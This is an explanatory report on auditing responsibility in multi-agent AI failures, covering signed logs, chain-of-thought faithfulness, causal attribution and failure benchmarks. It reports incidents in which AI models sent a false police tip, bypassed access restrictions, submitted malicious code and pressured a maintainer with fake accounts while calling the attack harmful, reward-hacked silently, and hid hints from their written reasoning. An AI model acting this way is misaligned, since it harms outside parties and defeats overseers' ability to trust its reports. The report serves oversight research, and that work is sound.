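| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified | The signature is valid, the cited messages exist, the delivery receipts agree and the seal is intact | The checker's halt |
| Suspect | At least one of these checks fails | A release whose signature doesn't match the supervisor's key |
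| Missing | Another message cites it, or a receipt exists for it, but the message is gone | The file lookup from which the planner took the account number |

Only certified messages go into the graph. The auditor reports the others separately, as reasons for doubt. If a manager forges a message to blame the planner, the message fails the checks and the graph stays the same.

Deleting a message doesn't reliably hide responsibility either. Suppose the supervisor persuades a colleague to remove the release from the log. The payment still cites the release and the payment service still has a receipt, so Audita lists the release as missing and names its author. The auditor can no longer prove what the supervisor did, but has no grounds to clear them.

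Assuming nobody steals a signing key, Du and Chen prove that forging or deleting sealed messages can't strengthen the certified case against someone whose own messages all pass the checks, and that destroying evidence against a culprit leaves a visible gap. Clearing someone completely also requires that every influence went through the recorded channel, which is unlikely in an office where people talk to one another. They tested the system on language models solving school mathematics problems and on simulated robot accidents, where forged messages didn't change its verdicts.

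### When the log is gone

If the company's own log is missing, the auditor can turn to records held by others, such as the bank, the phone company or a second writer. Text the agents left behind, such as a report several agents wrote together, may also contain clues.

It is hard to tell which agent wrote what when the records don't name the agents. In the recovery experiments that Nian and colleagues describe, attribution accuracy fell to between 21.51% and 24.45% when the agents' identities were removed. A technique called implicit execution tracing hides each agent's identity in its wording, using a secret key that slightly shifts the agent's choice of words. The shift is too small for a reader to notice, but a program with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage and where one took over from another.

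Nian and colleagues claim to recover only part of the information needed to assign responsibility. The company must also have set up the technique in advance, which requires some control over how the model generates text. A method based on word statistics can recover little from an account number or a one-line command. It would miss the supervisor's release altogether, because a person made it with a click, and no agent's text would show who had authorised it or why.

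### Records that nobody queried

Records help only if someone looks at them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description.

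Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The tip had gone to spam and no detective had acted on it, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and several others. In the others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring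 reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic quoted the tip word for word, so the record had presumably existed since July. A daily query for forms submitted to outside websites would have found the tip the next morning.

A program checking the model's written instructions one by one could well have marked the form submission as compliant. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Companies therefore need some queries that look for unusual or consequential actions, whether or not a rule forbids them.

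Nian and colleagues suggest measuring the time between a violation and its discovery. The refund company could keep that time to a few hours by running the five-second query every evening. The supervisor's release would then be on the list on the day of the payment, when the bank might still be able to recall the money.

Someone has to read the list, so Sato's draft sends alerts to the internal auditors and logs when each one acknowledges them. If the company had received forty alerts about hasty releases before the $48,000 refund, an outside auditor could find out who had acknowledged them and when.

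## Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Sealed records and a second account can confirm that somebody entered "confirmed with customer by phone" when they released the payment. Whether those five words are the reason for the release is a separate question. People and AI models both give reasons that turn out not to be the real ones, and there are three ways in which it can happen:

- **A lie.** The supervisor knew that nobody had called the customer and wrote the opposite.
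- **An honest mistake about one's own motives.** There was a call, and the supervisor sincerely thinks it settled the matter. In fact they release almost every halt from this checker, with or without a call.
- **A reason composed afterwards.** The supervisor clicked "release" out of habit. Then the form asked for a reason, so they supplied one that sounded right.

The categories overlap, because someone can come up with a reason afterwards and sincerely believe it. The log entry would look the same in every case, but the remedy differs. The company can discipline a supervisor who lied, but if the supervisor was honestly mistaken, there is nobody to punish and the company has a control that doesn't work.

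Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. A reason can be true and still unfaithful, so the auditor has to check both whether it is true and whether it affected the decision.

### What people can report about their own choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little direct access to the causes of their decisions. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly about position, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had mattered.

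In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named a product of a certain type. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, word pairs like this doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students tended to explain that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people infer the reasons for what they did from general beliefs about what causes that kind of behaviour. As evidence, they reported that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same causes as the participants gave. If that's right, an auditor who reads "confirmed with customer by phone" may mainly be learning what a supervisor is supposed to do before releasing a payment.

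Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that each participant in these experiments experienced only one version and so couldn't know how they would have behaved in another. They also thought the theory was hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could dismiss any correct report as a lucky guess. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggested that shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the pair they had seen most recently. Position would then have affected only the order of the comparisons, and "this pair seemed better knitted" could have been an honest account of how the choice felt. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people report quite accurately what they are attending to during a task, but do worse when asked later why they did it.

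Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's stated reasons by secretly swapping what they had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In most of the other swaps, participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One participant said he liked earrings, though only the woman he had rejected was wearing them.

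The effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, has also appeared outside the laboratory. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked 180 supermarket customers to taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly swapped the samples before asking about the one they preferred. The customers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

Little was at stake in either study, although the researchers had promised some of the supermarket customers their chosen jam or tea as a gift. Some participants may also have been too polite to object. Somebody who gives a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make may still be right about why they made their real choices. But a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence of the real reason on its own, because participants explained the swapped faces much as they explained their real choices.

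Better questioning seems to help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants to describe in detail how they had decided. These participants detected 80% of the swaps. An auditor who interviews the supervisor should therefore do so early, and ask what was on the screen, which phone they used and what the customer told them, before asking why they released the payment. (Unlike the participants in these experiments, the supervisor has a job to lose, so the auditor can't assume that they are trying to be accurate.)

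### Planting an influence in a model's input

Models are easier to test because researchers can run one on the same input hundreds of times and change one thing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as the chain of thought. Researchers usually test its faithfulness as follows:

1. They find questions that the model answers correctly.
2. They ask the questions again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A.
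3. They keep the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint presumably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the chain of thought admits that the hint had an influence.

*CRoS* (2026) defines the score as the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint. If a model switches its answer on 60 questions out of 100 and acknowledges the hint in 15 of those 60, it scores 25%. The test works best with open-ended questions, because a model can pick the hinted option in a multiple-choice test by guessing.

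Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this kind of test with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For improper hints, such as information obtained through unauthorised access, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of honesty.

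The same study trained models in six environments where a planted flaw let them earn points for wrong answers. They learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six environments, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

### When a model has to write out its reasoning

These hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. If a hint takes more reasoning to use, the model may have to do that reasoning in its chain of thought, where an auditor can read it.

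METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning revealed how they reached their answers. It used mathematics problems too hard for the models to solve. Each problem came with a clue, so a correct answer meant that the model had used it. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to a brainteaser buried in an email. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

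That result depends on METR's relaxed definition of faithfulness, which accepts reasoning that either discloses the use of the clue or shows every major step in working it out. The strict definition requires disclosure. In METR's illustration, a model attributes the numbers to a dream but then does the clue's arithmetic openly, which meets only the relaxed definition. The models were not reliably faithful under the strict definition, even with complicated clues. METR also used a prompt it describes as rather unnatural, because the models otherwise tended to ignore the clues.

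An auditor may care more about whether a reader can detect the clue's influence than whether the model discloses it. METR gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue. That model detected 99.3% of the runs in which a clue had been used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one.

Newer models behave in a broadly similar way. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) tested eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions per model. When the hints were simple, every model followed them without mentioning them more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hints required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that followed such a hint generally wrote out the calculation.

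Inability could partly explain why models rarely conceal a hint's influence, since a model that has to write out its reasoning to decode a hint can't follow it secretly. But Dhoot also examined hints that models could decode without writing anything, and the models still concealed the influence less than 30% of the time. Models also differ in how much they need to write down. Most needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. An auditor therefore can't assume that a reliability figure for one model applies to its successor.

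*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. The researchers gave four open models difficult diagnosis tasks and looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without written reasoning. In one medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either.

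The two findings are compatible. A model may need written reasoning for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer without any written reasoning. If the checker agent has to add up twelve invoices before it decides whether to halt a refund, the sums will probably appear in its reasoning. But if a foreign-sounding surname also makes a halt more likely, the reasoning may look complete without mentioning the name. Bürger and colleagues suspect that influences become visible once a model has to spend many consecutive steps on them, but they haven't tested this.

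Their method of putting a number on an unstated influence is simple enough for an auditor to use. Let *p*₁ be the rate of a given answer when the factor is present and *p*₀ the rate when it is absent. The share of answers that the factor must have influenced is at least

R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If the checker halts 60% of refunds to people with foreign-sounding surnames and 45% of the same refunds under other names, R is (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60, or 25%. If only 2% of the explanations for those halts mention the name, most of the name's influence is going unreported. But R is an overall rate for the checker. It can't identify which halts the name affected, so it can't show whether any particular explanation is accurate.

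### How much the text is worth as evidence

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for people who rely on a model's explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating a chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. It estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using the technique treat it this way, as do 38% of those on medical AI.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds that the hint test is too strict. A model performs many operations in parallel, and any explanation in ordinary language must omit most of them, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete but not false. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post, examines two much-cited 2023 papers that support the pessimistic view. According to the post, one of them rules out only the naive idea that the question affects the answer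 solely through the written reasoning.

The disagreement is partly about what the chain of thought is used for. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient's sex affected a diagnosis needs a complete list of influences, and the critics are right that a chain of thought can't be relied on to provide one. Someone who wants to know whether an agent worked through a complicated plan is much more likely to find that plan in the text. For an audit, a chain of thought is good evidence of the steps it contains, provided the model needed those steps, but weak evidence that nothing else influenced the result.

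A reason written after the decision needs a different test from an incomplete one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning. If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the model can bypass its own reasoning. The practical test is to edit the reasoning and let the model finish from there. For example, a checker's reasoning might give a mismatched account as the reason for a halt. If the checker still halts after someone edits that passage to report a match, the passage probably didn't produce the decision.

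### A model that attacked and answered that attacking was harmful

The most detailed public test of a stated reason concerns an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet and a hacking exercise against a simulated network. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

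The model's reasoning described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. If that belief explained the attack, the model should have stopped once it learned that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

During long tasks, the harness periodically replaces earlier text with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs, they then let the model continue the task with a simulator in place of the internet. In others, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm real people and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

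After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack, including in every run with 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The stated reason fails the test, because the attacks continued without the belief that was supposed to justify them. The experiment doesn't establish what the real reason was. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect, since they had no access to details of the model's training.

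They also listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, in their judgement, that Mythos 5 gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest errors would presumably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well.

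Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. But this mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. All the tests involved hacking exercises, and the models under investigation produced both the reasoning and the answers, so neither can independently confirm the other.

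Anthropic had already drawn a similar lesson from its own incidents. In July it had reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. In its reasoning during one of those incidents, Mythos 5 clearly recognised only about 1% of the evidence as coming from the real internet. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to be real.

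The way the company asked also changed the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% of answers when the question described them as private notes that the operators wouldn't read. An auditor who questions an agent should therefore prepare more than one wording of each question in advance, try them all and keep every answer.

Sometimes testing supports the stated reason. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but wrote that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Its mistaken belief that the attack was authorised seems to have influenced what it did.

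An agent's reasons for holding back deserve the same scrutiny. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues compared the reasons models gave when they didn't go through with an attack. Claude Opus 5 and several others mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. A payment agent that refuses a refund because the bank's website is down will probably pay when the website comes back.

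### Reading the model's internal activity

It would be better not to rely on the model's own account at all. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have built tools that turn them into text. The best-known is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes its two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone. Nobody has to label the data by hand.

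A description of a model's activation can contain enough information to recover the activation and still include invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that with more training, descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do but also contained more unsupported details. A different training method slowed the increase in unsupported details without losing the improvement in prediction.

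Even an accurate description may not give a reason. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for reading activations, including this one. An AI investigator had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and none of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the factor and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. When a change altered the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. These tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had deliberately trained a hidden quirk into the model.

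Anthropic used such tools in its incident review and found weak signs that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The company still placed the most trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

The review combined an autoencoder, which can invent details, with the template lens, which only scores single words. When both pointed to similar concepts, Anthropic treated this as meaningful evidence that the model's activations contained those concepts, but still found such results hard to interpret with confidence.

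An auditor can reasonably use tools like these to find passages worth a closer look, but shouldn't base a finding on them. The tools usually won't be available, because a company that rents its models over the internet doesn't receive the models' activations. Only the provider could run them.

### Five tests for a stated reason

The auditor should start with the cheapest tests, which also tend to be the most decisive.

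| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the facts in the reason | That the reason is false | That a true fact influenced the decision |
| Check that the evidence existed before the act | That nobody could have relied on it | That anybody did rely on it |
| Compare similar cases | Whether the cited factor usually goes with a different decision | What happened in this case |
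| Replay the decision without the cited factor | How often an agent decides the same way without it | What decided one particular run, or why a person acted |
| Compare a second account | Whether an independent record or witness agrees | The motive, if both accounts rely on the same person's word |

An auditor can check a stated reason against the facts. "Confirmed with customer by phone" is true only if a call took place and the customer confirmed something. Suppose the phone system has no record of such a call. Before relying on the missing record, the auditor should look for incoming as well as outgoing calls, check the previous few days, and search under every number the customer uses. The supervisor can also volunteer the bill for a private mobile. If nothing turns up, the reason is probably false, though the auditor can't exclude a call on a phone nobody has mentioned.

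Only 2.9 seconds passed between the halt and the release, so any call must have come before the halt. The planner passed on the wrong account number at 10:01:58.0, 16.3 seconds before the release. Nobody could have called the customer, read out the number and received an answer in that time while also dealing with the halt. In a call before then, the customer might have confirmed the amount, or that they wanted a refund at all, but couldn't have confirmed the wrong number unless it was already in their file. This argument holds even if the phone log is incomplete.

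**Similar cases.** To test whether phone calls affect the supervisor's decisions, the auditor should compare decisions made with and without a call, among refunds of similar size that the checker halted for the same reason. Comparing all halts could be misleading. Suppose the supervisor handled 250 halts in six months, and the phone system shows a call before 50 of the decisions. The supervisor released 48 of those 50 payments (96%) and 190 of the other 200 (95%). The similar rates suggest that calls made almost no difference and the supervisor releases payments by habit. But if the supervisor called only about doubtful refunds, the calls could have led them to release payments they would otherwise have refused.

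Comparisons like this are the main way to detect an honest mistake about motives. Hospital reviewers similarly check doctors' stated reasons for overriding warnings against patients' charts.

Replay, which means rerunning a decision with one fact changed, is much more useful for the checker agent than for the supervisor, whose original circumstances can't be recreated. The company could show supervisors some old halts with the call details removed, but they would know it was a test and take more care. Suppose the checker's stated reason for a halt was that the recipient's account didn't match the customer's file. The auditor restores the same model version, harness version and input, then runs the decision 30 times with the mismatch and 30 times with a matching account. If the checker halts 28 times with the mismatch and three times without it, the stated reason is well supported. By the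 formula above, the mismatch influenced at least 25 of the 28 halts, or 89%. If the checker still halts 27 times without the mismatch, something else is causing the halts, perhaps the size of the refund.

The edit should change only one thing. Karvonen and colleagues discard experiments that altered several factors at once, as well as those where trivial rewording changed the result. They give a good example of a clean edit. A model misread a short piece of code in 26 runs out of 30, and renaming two misleading labels reduced that to one in 30. A full investigation of one behaviour, with between five and 15 such experiments, cost them about one or two dollars. For the company, the harder part will be keeping the exact input and getting access to the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn. (Replay can also help to measure how much an event contributed to the loss, which is a different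 use of it.)

The console's log shows only what the supervisor entered, so it can't independently confirm their claim. The customer is a better witness, and the auditor can ask them whether anybody called and what about. The auditor should also interview the supervisor before revealing what the phone system shows, and ask for details that somebody else can check. In the Hearsay study, readers of AI agents' logs likewise did better when they looked for the traces a claimed event should have left. If the supervisor remembers a long conversation with this customer and the customer remembers none, the auditor can report the conflict but still doesn't know who is right.

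The evidence supports a finding that no call confirmed the account before the release, but not that the supervisor lied. They may have confused two customers, or selected the sentence from a list of recent entries without reading it. The auditor can narrow this down by searching for the same five words elsewhere. Confusion is quite plausible if there was a real call about another refund that morning, but not if the words appear on 40 releases and the phone system has no call for any of them.

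It is easier to show that the stated reason for the release is false than to establish the actual one. Habit fits the 2.9 seconds and the release rates best, but nobody recorded it, so the auditor should report it as an inference, separate from the finding about the call.

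## Assigning responsibility from the rebuilt chain

The company also needs to know how much the supervisor's release of the payment mattered. In the rebuilt graph, five earlier entries lead to the $48,000 payment, but the graph shows only that each could have influenced it. The usual way to find out which ones did is the but-for test, which means asking whether the loss would have happened without a particular event.

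The planner's mistake and the supervisor's release both count as causes. The customer would have received the money if the planner had passed on the right account number, and the company would have kept it if the supervisor had left the halt in place. The second claim assumes that the halt had reached the payment service and that nobody else would have released it. An auditor who has to name one culprit must leave out one of these causes, and the company may then fail to fix it.

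Small changes to the case make a single name even less useful:

- Two supervisors each release the halt, and either release is enough. Without one of them the money still leaves, so neither release passes the but-for test and neither supervisor seems to have caused anything.
- The halt gets lost on its way to the payment service, so the payment goes ahead anyway. The supervisor releases a halt that was never in force, which is careless but changes nothing. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because another cause did the work.
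- A finance manager is supposed to review every large release before the money leaves, and never does. This cause is an omission, which may not have an entry in the log at all.

### Actual cause and degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles backups and shared causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned it into a measure of how much an event mattered. Under the definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

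1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a change to some other facts, under which the outcome depends on the event. As long as the event happens, the outcome must also happen under that contingency, even after an auditor resets any of the steps in between to what they really were.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

The but-for test is the special case in which no other facts have to change. With two supervisors, the contingency is that one of them didn't release the halt. The loss then depends on the other's release, so both releases are actual causes.

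Resetting the steps deals with pre-emption. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without the reset, Billy's throw would look like a cause, because the bottle would have depended on it if Suzy hadn't thrown. The reset restores the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so his throw no longer breaks the bottle in that contingency and isn't a cause.

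A supervisor who releases a halt that never arrived is in Billy's position. If the halt had arrived, the payment would have depended on the release. But the release actually lifted nothing, and once that fact is restored to the scenario, the release no longer leads to the payment.

An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that event. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

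| Event | Other changes needed (k) | Degree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner passes on the wrong number | 0 | 1 |
| Supervisor releases the halt | 0 | 1 |
| One of two releases, when one was enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| One of three releases, when two were needed | 1 | 1/2 |
| One vote in an 11–0 majority | 5 | 1/6 |
| One winning vote in a 6–5 majority | 0 | 1 |
| Checker halts the refund | Not a cause | 0 |

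If *n* people approve something that needs *m* approvals, then *n* − *m* of them have to change their minds before any one of the others becomes decisive. Each approver's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(*n* − *m* + 1). If a measure needs six votes and passes 11–0, each voter's degree is 1/(11 − 6 + 1), or 1/6.

These degrees need not add up to one, so they are not shares of the blame. The planner and the supervisor each have a degree of 1. So do the payment agent and the employee who asked for the refund, because no money would have left without them. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6.

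An insurer who wants shares can use the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. It gives the planner and the supervisor half each if both were needed for the loss, but it also gives two supervisors half each if either one's release would have been enough. The degrees of responsibility distinguish these cases, with 1 each in the first and 1/2 each in the second.

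If ten people approve a payment that needed only one approval, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10, so a careless supervisor could lower their own degree by getting colleagues to approve it too. The degree measures how much the outcome depended on an act, and reveals little about how badly anyone behaved. Still, it seems to fit people's intuitions fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation, reports an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to group members better than a simple but-for test did.

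The degree of responsibility also depends on how the auditor models the case. In a simple model that ignores whose rock hit first, Suzy's degree is 1/2. In a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle, it is 1, because the auditor can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it. If the auditor rules out a miss by Billy as unrealistic, since his aim was perfect, Suzy's degree is 1/2 again. An auditor who reports a degree should therefore publish the model used to calculate it.

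### Asking a model to find the culprit

Most research on automatic attribution aims to identify a single responsible agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, a language model has to identify the responsible agent and the step with the earliest decisive mistake. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The human annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

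Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the benchmark's two parts, in which runs average nine and 29 steps:

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
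| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the difference between 35.7% and 39.3% is probably one run. Even the best model picked the wrong step in almost half of the short runs and more than half of the long ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same weakness in several specialised methods, all of which were markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

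A model's internal activity may indicate the responsible step more accurately than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen 7B, while it read the short runs. The classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the best method of asking the model directly. Training also improves accuracy. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on runs in which researchers had replayed or planted faults. It beat much larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

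A more serious problem is that the labels may not identify causes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used four leading models as judges to mark the first mistake in failed programming runs. They then restarted the programming agent from points along each run and estimated its chance of success. That chance should drop at a step that ruined the run, but for 66% of the labels it didn't drop at the marked step. Only seven of 188 answers named the decisive step, and judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs in one group and all ten in another.

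These results concern single programming agents, and an early mistake can deserve attention even if the run later succeeds. But they are a good reason not to let a model assign blame just by reading the refund log. A model that reads about a planner, a checker and a supervisor will probably find a fault in one of them, whether or not that fault affected the outcome.

The benchmark's 2026 successor avoids guesswork in the labels. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, plants an error and keeps the run if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks, each with a known error. The method has its own difficulties:

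- *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.
- *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the eight text systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the planted error. A program could learn to look for the gap without understanding the failure.

Some other benchmarks no longer require a single culprit. In Aegis, the task is to identify every faulty agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several plausible attributions for the same failure and combines the answers from repeated runs of a model before scoring them.

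### Running the counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They want anyone who blames a past event to restore the system to a point mid-run, change only that event in what the agent sees, and let the agent continue. For the planner's mistake, that means giving the payment agent the right account number and checking where it sends the money.

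The restored system has to behave like the original, which can be difficult to achieve. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

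The mismatches never changed the final score in this test, which used a fixed program instead of a language model. Even so, agreement between copies proves little, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Before changing anything, the refund company's auditor should replay the incident as it happened and compare the result with the log.

### Gate, grade and replay

Du and Chen built such replays into Audita, the system whose signed messages cite the messages they respond to. It works out responsibility in three steps:

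1. **Gate.** The software drops every message whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the outcome. The release of a lost halt would go no further than this.
2. **Grade.** It builds a causal model from the remaining messages and gives each party the highest degree that any of its messages earns. Taking the highest stops a party from lowering its degree by splitting one instruction into three.
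3. **Replay.** It runs the incident again without the suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.

An omission counts as an event in the model only if somebody had a duty to act. Without that limit, everyone in the company who failed to stop the refund would be a cause of the loss.

If the company can re-run everything exactly, one replay without the cause settles the matter. With models rented over the internet it can't, so Audita compares many replays with and without the suspected cause. The observed fall in risk must be at least

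δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2*n*)

where δ is the chosen margin, α the accepted chance of a false report and *n* the number of replays of each kind. With 100 replays of each kind and α at 5%, the second term is about 0.30. If the company wants to show that the planner's mistake raised the risk of a loss by at least 10 percentage points, it has to observe a fall of about 40 points. For an event as decisive as a wrong account number, that should be easy. For a badly worded instruction that makes a mistake slightly more likely, it would take thousands of replays.

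A person's act is simple to remove, because the auditor only has to leave the halt in place, without simulating the supervisor's mind. Deciding what would have happened next is difficult. If a colleague would have released the same halt an hour later, leaving it in place would only have delayed the loss.

### Duty, breach, causation and harm

A careless supervisor and a payment agent that followed its instructions both have a degree of 1, so the degrees can't distinguish them. Audita therefore follows the law of negligence and reports which duties each party had, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and how large the harm was.

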